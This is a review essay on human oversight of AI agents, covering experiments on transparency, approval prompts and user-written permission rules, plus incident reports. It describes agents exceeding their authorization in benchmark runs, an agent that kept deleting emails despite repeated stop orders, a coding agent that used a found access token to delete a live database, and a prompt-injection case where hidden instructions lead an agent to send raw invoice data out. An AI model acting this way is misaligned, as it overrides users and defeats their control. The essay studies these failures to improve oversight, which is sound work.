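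Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If rejecting good advice does 1 unit of harm and accepting bad advice does 10, the total harm rises from 10 + 40 = 50 to 2 + 60 = 62. The more harmful display would look better in an experiment that reported only overall accuracy. Studies of transparency therefore need to report correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, as Mercado and colleagues did.

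Gegoff and colleagues tested whether the problem comes from the extra information or from the recommendation that usually accompanies it. They had 142 students choose the better of two unmanned vehicles for each of 120 missions, with 60 seconds per choice. The correct choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily an enemy could detect the vehicle, after adjusting for conditions such as traffic. One group saw only the raw figures. A second also saw the system's scores, and a third saw how it had calculated them. Each student received recommendations for only half the missions.

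The system sometimes made mistakes, such as ignoring traffic on a vehicle's route, and students in the second and third groups had to say whether its information was accurate. The study is therefore especially relevant to AI agents, whose status reports can also be wrong.

Students chose faster and more accurately with recommendations, but they were worse at telling accurate information from inaccurate information. The extra information sped up decisions, reduced workload and increased trust, but it significantly improved accuracy only when a recommendation came with it.

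Which version is better depends on the decision. For a choice that people make hundreds of times and where mistakes matter little, showing the recommendation is probably worthwhile even though people check less carefully. For a rare, irreversible decision, an interface could show the evidence first and ask for the person's own judgment before revealing the system's recommendation. This design follows from the results, but the experiment did not test it.

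The review by Van de Merwe and colleagues includes another possible sign of weaker checking. When transparent software recommended alternative airports for diverted flights, airline pilots spent less effort verifying the plans. This saved time if the display contained everything they needed, but it made them less likely to find out if something important was missing.

Another option is to let people choose how much information they see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* tested this with 73 students, who each completed 150 missions. The researchers based the sample size partly on their earlier studies, in which more transparency improved the accuracy of automation use by 0.43 standard deviations. They call this a small to medium effect, whereas the meta-analysis found a large one. The benefit seems to vary considerably with the task and display, so a single average is a poor guide to how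 much a new interface will help.

### Letting people adjust the result

Control can affect whether people use automation. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to make forecasts, such as how well students had scored on a standardized math test. Participants earned more for accuracy and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect.

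People were considerably more likely to choose the model if they could adjust its forecasts. This improved their performance, because the model was generally more accurate than they were. People who could move a forecast by only a few points were about as willing to use the model as those who could move it further. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe that the model was better than they were.

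This is useful evidence for "user control and freedom" when users reject a good system, but weak evidence that control makes a system safer. The experiments measured whether people would adopt a model that was right more often than they were. A safety control matters when the system is badly wrong, and being allowed to adjust a forecast by two points would barely reduce a 40-point error.

The finding also implies a risk that a company could increase users' acceptance of an agent by letting them edit the wording of its emails but not stop it from sending them.

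### Better in routine work, worse when it fails

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree is low if a system only gathers or analyzes information for a person, higher if it recommends an action, and higher still if it carries the action out.

Higher automation clearly improved performance while the system worked, and it tended to reduce workload. But people had poorer situation awareness and performed worse when the automation failed. These losses were most likely when automation moved from analyzing information to selecting an action. Gegoff and colleagues found something similar in a single experiment, where adding a recommendation weakened students' ability to spot bad information.

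Whether a higher degree of automation is worthwhile depends on how often it fails. Let g be the gain from higher automation on each task that goes well, L the extra loss on each task that fails, and f the probability of failure. Higher automation is better on average when (1 − f)g > fL, or

f < g / (g + L)

Suppose an agent that works without supervision saves a developer 10 minutes on each routine task it completes successfully. When it fails, the developer has lost track of what it was doing and needs an extra eight hours (480 minutes) to repair the damage. The higher degree of automation saves time overall only if the agent fails on fewer than 10/490 of the tasks, or about 2%.

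The time lost to each failure (L) may rise as the failure rate (f) falls. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable automation makes its supervisor less likely to notice a failure and step in effectively. If failures fell from 2% to 0.5% but each took four times as long to repair, the developer's average benefit would rise only from about 0.2 to 0.35 minutes per task.

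Automation need not cancel its own benefits, because a developer who rehearses recovering from a failure could keep L down even if real failures are rare. The formula also lets routine savings offset harm, which is reasonable when the harm is a developer's lost time but not when it is a patient's death or a customer's stolen identity.

It is hard to get all the benefits of higher automation without the losses. Better displays may reduce those losses, since awareness improved in several transparency experiments. But the third nuclear experiment gives reason for doubt, because the additional screens did not help operators when automation ran the whole plant, which was when they most needed help.

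### How far the results apply to present AI systems

Failures are far more common in these experiments than they should be in a working product. Mercado's software chose the wrong plan in three of eight missions, so participants had good reason to check it every time. A realistic study of an agent that made one serious mistake in 1,000 decisions would require thousands of decisions per person. Laboratory results therefore probably underestimate how often people overlook a rare failure.

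Most of the experiments also used displays that described the simulation correctly or contained only errors the researchers had planned. A language model can produce a false account of its work that nobody planned. The finding that transparency improves accuracy should therefore apply better to displays built from software records than to summaries the model writes. Gegoff's experiment, in which students had difficulty spotting bad information, is more relevant to those summaries.

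Volunteers watch the screen more closely than a busy employee would, but they may also be more relaxed in a simulator because nothing can hurt them. Albers cites an experiment by Poisson and colleagues, who repeated a simulator study in a car on a test track, with a hidden person simulating the automation. Participants looked up from other activities more often in the car but reacted to takeover requests equally fast in both settings. An office worker supervising an agent faces no physical danger, so in this respect the office resembles the simulator more than the car.

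Tasks also differ in how easily a person can check the answer, and extra information helps less if the person cannot tell what a correct answer would look like. Gegoff's students had two options, and a careful person could work out the correct one from the figures on the screen. Someone reviewing an agent's plan to reorganize a database may have no comparable way to check it within a minute.

The effect of clear, readable status displays should hold best despite these differences, because it depends mainly on human eyesight, attention and learned conventions, which stay the same when a language model replaces a script. The same interface was better in the simulator and on the test track, which also supports this. But the size of the benefit will vary, and a clear display of false information may do harm.

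Recommendations will probably also still lead users to check less, and this effect could well be stronger with language models. Their recommendations come in fluent text that can make a weak case sound convincing, and each correct answer gives users another reason to stop checking. Performance will probably still suffer more when a higher level of automation fails, because people who have not followed a task need time to understand it, whatever software was doing it. A capable agent may shorten that time by explaining the situation, but only if the fault has not affected its explanation.

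The finding that transparency adds no workload is the least likely to carry over to AI agents. It comes mostly from experiments with displays that used a few icons or bars to describe a fixed set of vehicles. An agent can produce pages of reasons for a single task, and an operator may supervise several agents. The researchers also chose what to put on the screen, so participants did not have to decide which of hundreds of messages to read.

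## Experiments with AI agents

A language model agent can write a plan that reads well but is wrong, unlike the scripted automation in most experiments on cars, drones and control rooms. Researchers have begun to test whether people notice such mistakes when they can edit the agent's plan, watch its work or approve its actions.

### Editing plans and checking steps

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people six everyday tasks to complete with an agent in a simulation. The agent, which ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, wrote a plan and then turned each main step into one action, such as a payment. One group accepted everything the agent did. A second could edit the plan, a third could approve, correct or replace each action, and a fourth could do both. The plans were flawed for three of the tasks and correct for the rest.

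| Task | Fully automatic | Users edit the plan | Users check each action | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| **Average correct** | **54%** | **47%** | **53%** | **56%** |

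User involvement did not reliably improve the results. It helped people correct some errors, but they missed most. The currency plan put two transactions into one step, so the agent always left one out. Splitting the step would have fixed this, yet at most 13% of those who could edit the plan got the right result. In the two groups that could not edit it, 89% and 80% said they trusted the plan. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

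Participants could spot that flaw only if they remembered from a tutorial that each step produced only one action. The trip to Japan is a simpler test, because the plan was correct but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Checking each action raised success from 6% to 23%, but most of the checked trips still went wrong.

Users also made good plans worse. The plan for the alarms was perfect, but success fell from 95% to 75% when users could edit it. The researchers excluded four participants who produced more than three poor plans each, so the figures may slightly understate the effect.

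He and colleagues conclude that involving people did not help them judge when to trust the agent. The currency task supports this conclusion well. The credit card task is weaker evidence, because the researchers counted trust in its flawed plan as misplaced even though the agent got the right result from that plan 78% of the time.

Involvement had no significant effect on users' reported trust in the system. It increased their workload and lowered their confidence, though the lower confidence may have been appropriate because nearly half the results were wrong. A current agent would make fewer mistakes than GPT-3.5-turbo, which failed a third of the time even with a perfect plan. Users would then have fewer errors to fix, and their changes would more often risk making a good plan worse.

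Participants could not return to the plan once the agent had started. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that lets users do so. They can edit the plan and must accept it before work begins. They can then watch the agent use a web browser, pause the agent, change the remaining steps or take over the browser. The prototype also asks for approval before high-stakes actions.

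Mozannar and colleagues evaluated the prototype with standard benchmarks, simulated users, safety tests and a qualitative study of real users. A qualitative study can show where people get confused, but not how many more errors they catch with a plan editor than without one.

The team also had no data on when an agent should interrupt its user. They relied on informal use of the system and told the agent to ask for help or clarification only after the system's other agents had failed. This keeps interruptions rare, but it would not prompt an agent to ask if it had misunderstood its task and detected no failure.

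The prototype's designers expected that agreeing on a plan would let people monitor the work less closely. Developers already seem to make similar trade-offs. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that they set limits beforehand, planned with the agent, monitored it live and reviewed its work afterwards. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers review an agent's approval requests less closely when they watch its output and interrupt it as needed. Adding a second control may therefore weaken the first, and an experiment that tests each control separately would not detect this effect.

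### Finding errors in an agent's activity

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) studied how people locate errors in the record of an agent's work. According to a summary by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a display that helped people find errors faster also raised their false confidence. Speed alone is therefore a poor measure of such a display, since someone who quickly finds one error may stop looking for a second.

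*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied agents using websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example into buying something extra. Hossain and colleagues report that human oversight helped avoid the manipulation but increased people's mental load and narrowed their attention. Separate agent screens seem to have had the same effects on the nuclear operators.

### What an approval prompt should show

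Hossain and colleagues tested approval prompts for actions that look harmless by themselves. Suppose a user tells an agent to check supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called "report.csv". The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the user can't spot the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

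Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions about scripted requests, half of which were unsafe. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, each with a different prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
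| Also the user's original instructions and a full log | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

The last prompt stated that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would send it to the auditor. It linked to the relevant log entries but did not call the action a violation. That left the decision to the user, who no longer had to piece together the history.

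Most of the improvement came from showing more facts, and the benefit of rearranging them is uncertain. After adjustment, the last prompt reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps: users of each prompt approved 7 of 30 such requests. Both prompts also required much more effort than the short description.

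Unsafe requests are rare in ordinary use. If 10 in 1,000 requests were unsafe and people decided as they did in the experiment, then with the best prompt they would stop about eight of the ten but also refuse about 140 legitimate requests. Reviewing all 1,000 requests would take around nine hours, and few people would keep that up. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that too many uninformative prompts lead users to choose "always allow".

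Hossain and colleagues also tested the monitoring software behind the prompt on its own, with no person involved. It tracked which data went into each file and blocked actions that would have broken the user's restrictions or that it could not assess. In 120 runs with malicious content, it reduced completed violations from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks.

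This supports blocking clear violations automatically and reserving human attention for uncertain cases. However, the barrier depended on complete records, and the share of legitimate tasks completed fell to 77% when some were missing. The volunteers saw only correct statements of consequences, so the experiment does not show whether people would notice a wrong one.

### Letting users write the rules

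Users could avoid many prompts by setting rules in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through the same simulated day. The agent's 18 scripted actions consisted of 11 that the user's tasks required and 7 that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

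The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight required actions and referred the other ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. The third group set its own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

The group with its own rules blocked 40% of the overreaching actions, compared with 60% for the group that decided every action and 54% for the group with model review. After adjustment, the gap between the group with its own rules and the group that decided every action was 20.1 percentage points. The difference from model review was not statistically significant once Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

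The rules mostly failed because people left decisions until the agent asked. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions that the agent asked about. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead, users approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules permitted the other 15.

People who chose "never" for a category did not see its prompts, so those who did see them were probably more permissive to begin with. This difference cannot explain the whole result, because the 40% includes everything the "never" rules blocked. The result also does not depend on the most debatable action, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which nearly everyone approved. Without that call, people with their own rules approved 61% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 32% in the group that decided every action.

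Participants reported a high level of control in all three groups, so a survey alone would have missed the difference in protection.

One weakness of the study is that Yan first assigned people to the groups at random but later recruited more for the own-rules group only, to even out the numbers. The short session also favored approving every action, because the 18 prompts took under two and a half minutes in total. Writing rules cut the average number of prompts to 10.9 but did not reliably save time once setup was included.

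A better design, which Yan did not test, might suggest "never" for anything the task does not need. None of the day's tasks required access to private information, yet 23 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask" for it.

### When the agent is the user

Liu and colleagues asked how to design software that an agent can operate. They judged that five of Nielsen's ten heuristics help agents much as they help people: consistency, efficiency, recognition rather than recall, error prevention, and help with recovering from errors. Recognition matters because an agent can keep only a limited history of its work, so a label on the screen is easier to use than something it saw 20 steps earlier.

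The other five need changes. Liu and colleagues proposed four additional heuristics, which correspond to the problems roughly as follows.

| Nielsen's heuristic | What can go wrong for an agent | Added heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility of system status | The agent misses a brief message between screenshots | Keep important states visible |
| Minimalist design | It confuses icons that have no text | Keep important states visible |
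| Match with the real world | It does not know to swipe a page as if turning paper | Keep layouts and controls consistent |
| User control and freedom | It cannot find a hidden shortcut for going back | Give explicit controls at each step |
| Help and documentation | Searching the help pages makes the task longer | Provide ready-made procedures |

The researchers built versions of a document editor, each with the same 63 functions. The baseline followed Nielsen's ten heuristics, and the revised versions added one or all of the new heuristics. One revised version, for example, used labeled controls instead of dragging to rotate an image.

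With all four additions, the share of tasks completed rose from 0.13 to 0.59 for Qwen3-VL, from 0.12 to 0.54 for OpenCUA and from 0.21 to 0.61 for Agent-S3. The average time fell by about half for Qwen3-VL and Agent-S3. Each addition also helped by itself. The largest single gain came from documentation and ready-made procedures, which raised Qwen3-VL's success rate from 0.03 to 0.38.

Such large gains without any change to the agents are good evidence that an interface can be the main obstacle for a weak agent. They do not show how much typical software would benefit, because Liu and colleagues tested only one kind of program and wrote tasks that depended on the parts of the interface they had changed. The agents also used small models. Qwen3-VL had 8 billion parameters, OpenCUA had 7 billion, and Agent-S3 combined a small planning model with another 7-billion-parameter model. Stronger agents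 may already cope with unlabeled icons and unfamiliar layouts.

The comparison also reflects more than the difference between two sets of heuristics. The fully revised editor added documented procedures for agents to follow and a direct way to return to the previous state. Some baseline buttons showed their names only when the pointer hovered over them. A strict evaluator could call that a violation of Nielsen's "recognition rather than recall", in which case part of the gain came from following his list more closely.

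There is only weak evidence that the changes leave human users no worse off. Four volunteer researchers with backgrounds in computer science and AI compared six screenshots of each version per task and mostly rated the two versions as equal. They could judge the layout from screenshots, but not whether someone would finish a document more slowly or notice an agent's mistake.

Some changes could conflict with the needs of a person who shares the software with an agent. Liu and colleagues recommend a single explicit route through each task because alternatives can confuse an agent, but an experienced person may rely on a faster route. Large, clearly labeled controls should help both agents and people. However, a "Delete" button that an agent can find reliably is an improvement only if the agent uses it when the user wants it to.

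### How often agents exceed their authority

An agent can complete a task and still do things its user never authorized. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete. The agent provides the list but has already deleted several emails. The deleted emails turn out to be unimportant, so the agent would pass a test that checked only for harm.

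The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. They built 286 test tasks from these cases and variations on them. For each task, they specified what counted as completion and which actions the user had not authorized. The agents could always finish without taking unauthorized actions, but the researchers deliberately left those actions possible.

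The experiment tested four recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, at two levels of reasoning effort and in three software frameworks for running agents, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents performed an unauthorized action in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the 24 combinations of model, effort level and framework. A language model judged the runs, and a human reviewer agreed with its verdicts on authorization in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

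Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to overstep in one. That goes further than their evidence. They built the tasks from known failures and included pressures that might lead an agent to overstep, so the everyday rate could be much lower. But they counted only the unauthorized actions they had listed for each task, so they may have missed others. The tasks also had a five-minute limit, and longer ones would give agents more opportunities to overstep.

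The comparisons within the study are more informative than the overall rate:

- **Completing the task:** 19.1% of completed runs included an unauthorized action, almost the same as the rate for all runs. A finished task is therefore no sign that the agent stayed within its authority.
- **More reasoning:** The rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, so paying for more reasoning did not help overall.
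- **Attacks:** In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under malicious instructions planted in their environment (17.6%). Defenses against attackers would leave the ordinary cases untouched.
- **Asking first:** Agents overstepped in 14.0% of runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, and in 21.6% of the others.

The last difference is only an association, and agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limit was easier to see. The simulated user also refused every unauthorized action agents proposed, whereas Yan's participants approved many. Although approval authorizes an action, a hurried person may approve something unwise that they would have ruled out in advance.

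The study implies that a written instruction, like a typed "stop", controls an agent only if the model interprets it correctly and follows it. Clearer wording may help, since the user in the email example asked for suggestions but never wrote "do not delete anything". Even with that instruction, though, the agent would still be able to delete emails.

Permissions enforced outside the model avoid this problem when the limit can be written as a permission, such as letting the email agent read the inbox but not delete from it. They work less well when the allowed and forbidden actions use the same tool. The agent with the invoices needs permission to send the auditor a file, so the software also has to check what the file contains, as Hossain and colleagues' monitor did. Some limits, such as "be polite to customers", are too vague for permissions or content checks and still depend on the model's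 judgment and a person's review.

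## Records of use and accident reports

Experiments with approval prompts last a few minutes or hours, and the participants know they are being studied. Companies that run AI agents can also count what people do with the same controls in ordinary work. These counts seldom show whether harm resulted, whereas accident reports describe harm, usually one case at a time.

### How people approve and interrupt agents

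The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which measured how the company's own customers use Claude Code. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, but they could switch to automatic approval. The study compared users by how many sessions they had completed and counted interruptions per turn, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

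| Behavior | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Let the agent run a session with no manual approval | About 20% of sessions (fewer than 50 sessions completed) | Over 40% of sessions (by 750 completed) |
| Interrupt the agent while it works | 5% of turns (around 10 sessions completed) | Around 9% of turns |

Anthropic concludes that experienced users change how they supervise, from checking each action to watching and stepping in. This is plausible, but the data also fit other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. Some may have wanted automatic approval from the start but found the setting only later. People who complete 750 sessions are also a self-selected group, since those who had bad experiences with the agent may have given up earlier.

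Interruptions rose by about 80% in relative terms, but The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted, and nobody knows how many of those turns they should have interrupted.

Most interruptions also seem to have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). In another 7% of cases, users had already received enough help. Privacy rules kept staff from reading the sessions, so Anthropic's own model sorted the reasons. The interruption rate is a poor measure of how well people catch harmful actions, although a correction could prevent an accident.

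The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

For agents that other companies build on its models, Anthropic could examine only individual actions, not whole sessions. In a sample of 998,481 actions, 73% appeared to have some human involvement and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. The figures for human involvement are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes detected involvement where there was none.

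Agents built on other companies' models may show different patterns. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar in which experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. This is consistent with the rise in automatic approval, but accepting finished code is a different decision from letting an agent run commands.

### What habitual approval does to a prompt

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of approval prompts. The article promotes "auto mode", in which software checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, so Anthropic had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

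Users who approve 97% of requests aren't necessarily careless, because a perfectly attentive user would approve that many if 97% of the requests were safe. Anthropic points out that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests they pay more attention to plans. But people also reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, so the two rates don't measure the same thing.

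A better test is whether people refuse a request they clearly should. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one approval prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. They refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

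Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more prompts. Habit is the obvious explanation, but testers who got through that many prompts may also have been quicker and less careful from the start.

These testers did far worse than the volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, who refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the shortest prompt. One of many differences between the tasks is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, while the testers saw one dangerous command among many routine ones, which is closer to real use. But the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone with a real database.

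The results also suggest roughly how much a person adds behind an automatic check. Auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of them, about 5%. The study did not test this arrangement, or one in which people see only the few requests that the software cannot settle. People in the second arrangement might look at those requests more carefully, or they might assume that the software had already checked them.

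Once users approve prompts out of habit, the prompts stop few dangerous actions, though they still interrupt the work and record that a person agreed. That record can shift blame onto the user, as Green warned about human oversight in government.

Many users no longer saw the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. About half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command.

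Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison comes closer to measuring harm than anything else in the usage data, but it is not an experiment. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing safer work. A model graded the harm. The sample included only flagged sessions from people who had agreed to share their data, so the 6.3% is not the rate for ordinary sessions.

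Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its experiment gives little reason to trust that review if it is one more prompt in a long series. A separate review of the whole change before the agent starts is more likely to work.

### Two air crashes and a car recall

Official investigators can recover flight recorders, examine wreckage and question the people involved, so their reports are much stronger evidence about a single event than a user's post online. Investigators rarely blame the interface alone.

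On January 20, 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It had been descending at about 3,300 feet a minute, roughly four times the correct rate. One explanation is that the crew wanted a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and entered "33" while the autopilot was in vertical speed mode. The same window served both modes, a design that Sarter and Woods criticized.

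The French commission of inquiry thought it fairly likely that the crew had confused the modes or selected the wrong value, but it could not establish the reason with certainty and did not completely rule out a fault in the control panel. It also found that the crew had changed their approach plan late, that radar guidance had caused a sudden peak in their workload, and that they had not checked each other's actions well enough. The aircraft had no ground proximity warning system. A clearer display window might have prevented a wrong entry, and a ground warning might still have saved the aircraft after one.

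The mode error in the second crash is better established. On July 6, 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The pilot had selected an autopilot mode that made the plane start to climb, then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. The autothrottle normally keeps the plane at its target speed, but these actions put it into a mode called HOLD, in which it no longer controlled speed. The crew's target was 137 knots, but the speed fell to about 103.

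The cockpit display showed the word HOLD, which literally satisfied "visibility of system status". But the word did not make clear that nothing was protecting the aircraft's speed, and the pilots noticed the falling speed too late. In its 2014 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board gave the probable cause as the unintended loss of automatic speed control, together with the crew's poor handling of the descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and delay in abandoning the landing. Contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, poor descriptions of it in Boeing's documents and Asiana's training, weak supervision by the instructor pilot, and fatigue.

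In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the US over Autosteer, which keeps a car in its lane but requires the driver to stay attentive and ready to take over. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had concluded that the system's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla issued a software update that made alerts more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed those checks.

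NHTSA closed its original investigation in April 2024 after reviewing 956 crashes. It excluded about half for reasons such as missing data or another driver's fault. In 211 of the rest, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. Others involved slippery roads or drivers who had accidentally overridden the steering. NHTSA found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role.

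At the same time, NHTSA opened a review of the remedy because cars that had received it were still crashing and the agency's own early tests had raised concerns. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. The heuristic "user control and freedom" would favor giving drivers that choice, but a limit meant to protect people from inattention is weak if an inattentive person can turn it off. The remedy could still have made crashes less common without preventing them all.

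### The inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment (work on making AI follow human intentions) at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email. According to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*, the agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks. She then told it to suggest what to archive or delete in her real inbox and to do nothing until she agreed. It began moving emails to the trash and the archive without showing her a plan.

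Willison, a software developer, describes Yue's screenshots on his blog. Yue wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent continued, and a comment in its commands read "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that she eventually ran to the computer and killed the processes by hand.

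Yue attributes the lost instruction to compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces earlier parts with a summary. Her real inbox was much larger than the test one, and she believes the summary left out her order to wait. This fits how such systems work, but it is her own diagnosis. When she asked the agent afterwards, it said that it remembered the instruction and had violated it, but this is also weak evidence because it is only the model's account of what happened.

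Her screenshots are good evidence that the agent did not stop despite several clear orders. They also show that she had noticed the problem, so the delay in stopping the agent came from the control. She could stop it externally by killing the processes, but only at the computer. The number of emails affected is less certain. Tom's Hardware writes that the agent was wiping the whole inbox, while the agent put the number in the hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, and presents the case as Yue's report. Emails in a trash folder or an archive can also usually be recovered.

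The case bears most directly on "user control and freedom", but it may also involve "recognition rather than recall". Several people told Yue that OpenClaw's software treats the message "stop", sent by itself, as a command. If they are right, the agent had a working stop command, but she would have had to know the exact word, and each of her messages contained other words. With a visible stop button, she would not have had to remember a command.

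### The database that disappeared in one call

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. In April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and Railway hosted the database.

This case is better documented than Yue's because the provider, Railway, published its own account on its blog. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab confirms that the agent found an access token, which works like a password, on the user's machine and used it to order the deletion. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway's website delayed such deletions for 48 hours so that customers could undo them, but the same order sent directly from another program took effect at once.

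The other details come mainly from Crane. Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports his account that the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it met a problem with its login details and decided to delete a storage volume to fix it. He also said that the newest recoverable backup was three months old. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, he had created the token only to manage web addresses and had no warning that it could delete data. Abdelwahab largely accepts this criticism, writing that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious.

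Early reports overstated the permanent loss. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, lists "significant data loss". Railway says it restored all the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's message confirming the recovery. Railway kept disaster backups separate from the customer's ordinary backups, which the interface showed as unavailable. The outage was still harmful. Crane said that more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

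A token that permits more than its owner realizes is a failure of "error prevention". It is also a failure of "visibility of system status", because nobody could see what authority the agent held. The website and the direct route behaved differently, which violated "consistency and standards". The lack of an undo violated "user control and freedom", and nine seconds was too short for anyone to intervene manually.

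In its "confession", which attracted much of the attention, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. If true, this resembles mode confusion, with the agent in the operator's place. But the confession is narration too, written after Crane asked for an explanation. The agent also quoted a rule against destructive "git commands", but git is a tool for storing versions of code, so the rule, read literally, would not have covered deleting a database.

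Railway changed the direct route within days. According to its *Undoable volume deletes* (May 1, 2026), deletions ordered this way can now also be undone for 48 hours. This works whether or not the agent understands the warning, and a company that has lost its live database will notice well before the 48 hours are up.

### The 48,000 files

The evidence is weakest for an alleged deletion in September 2026. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* cites a Reddit post that later disappeared. In the post, a developer said Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds.

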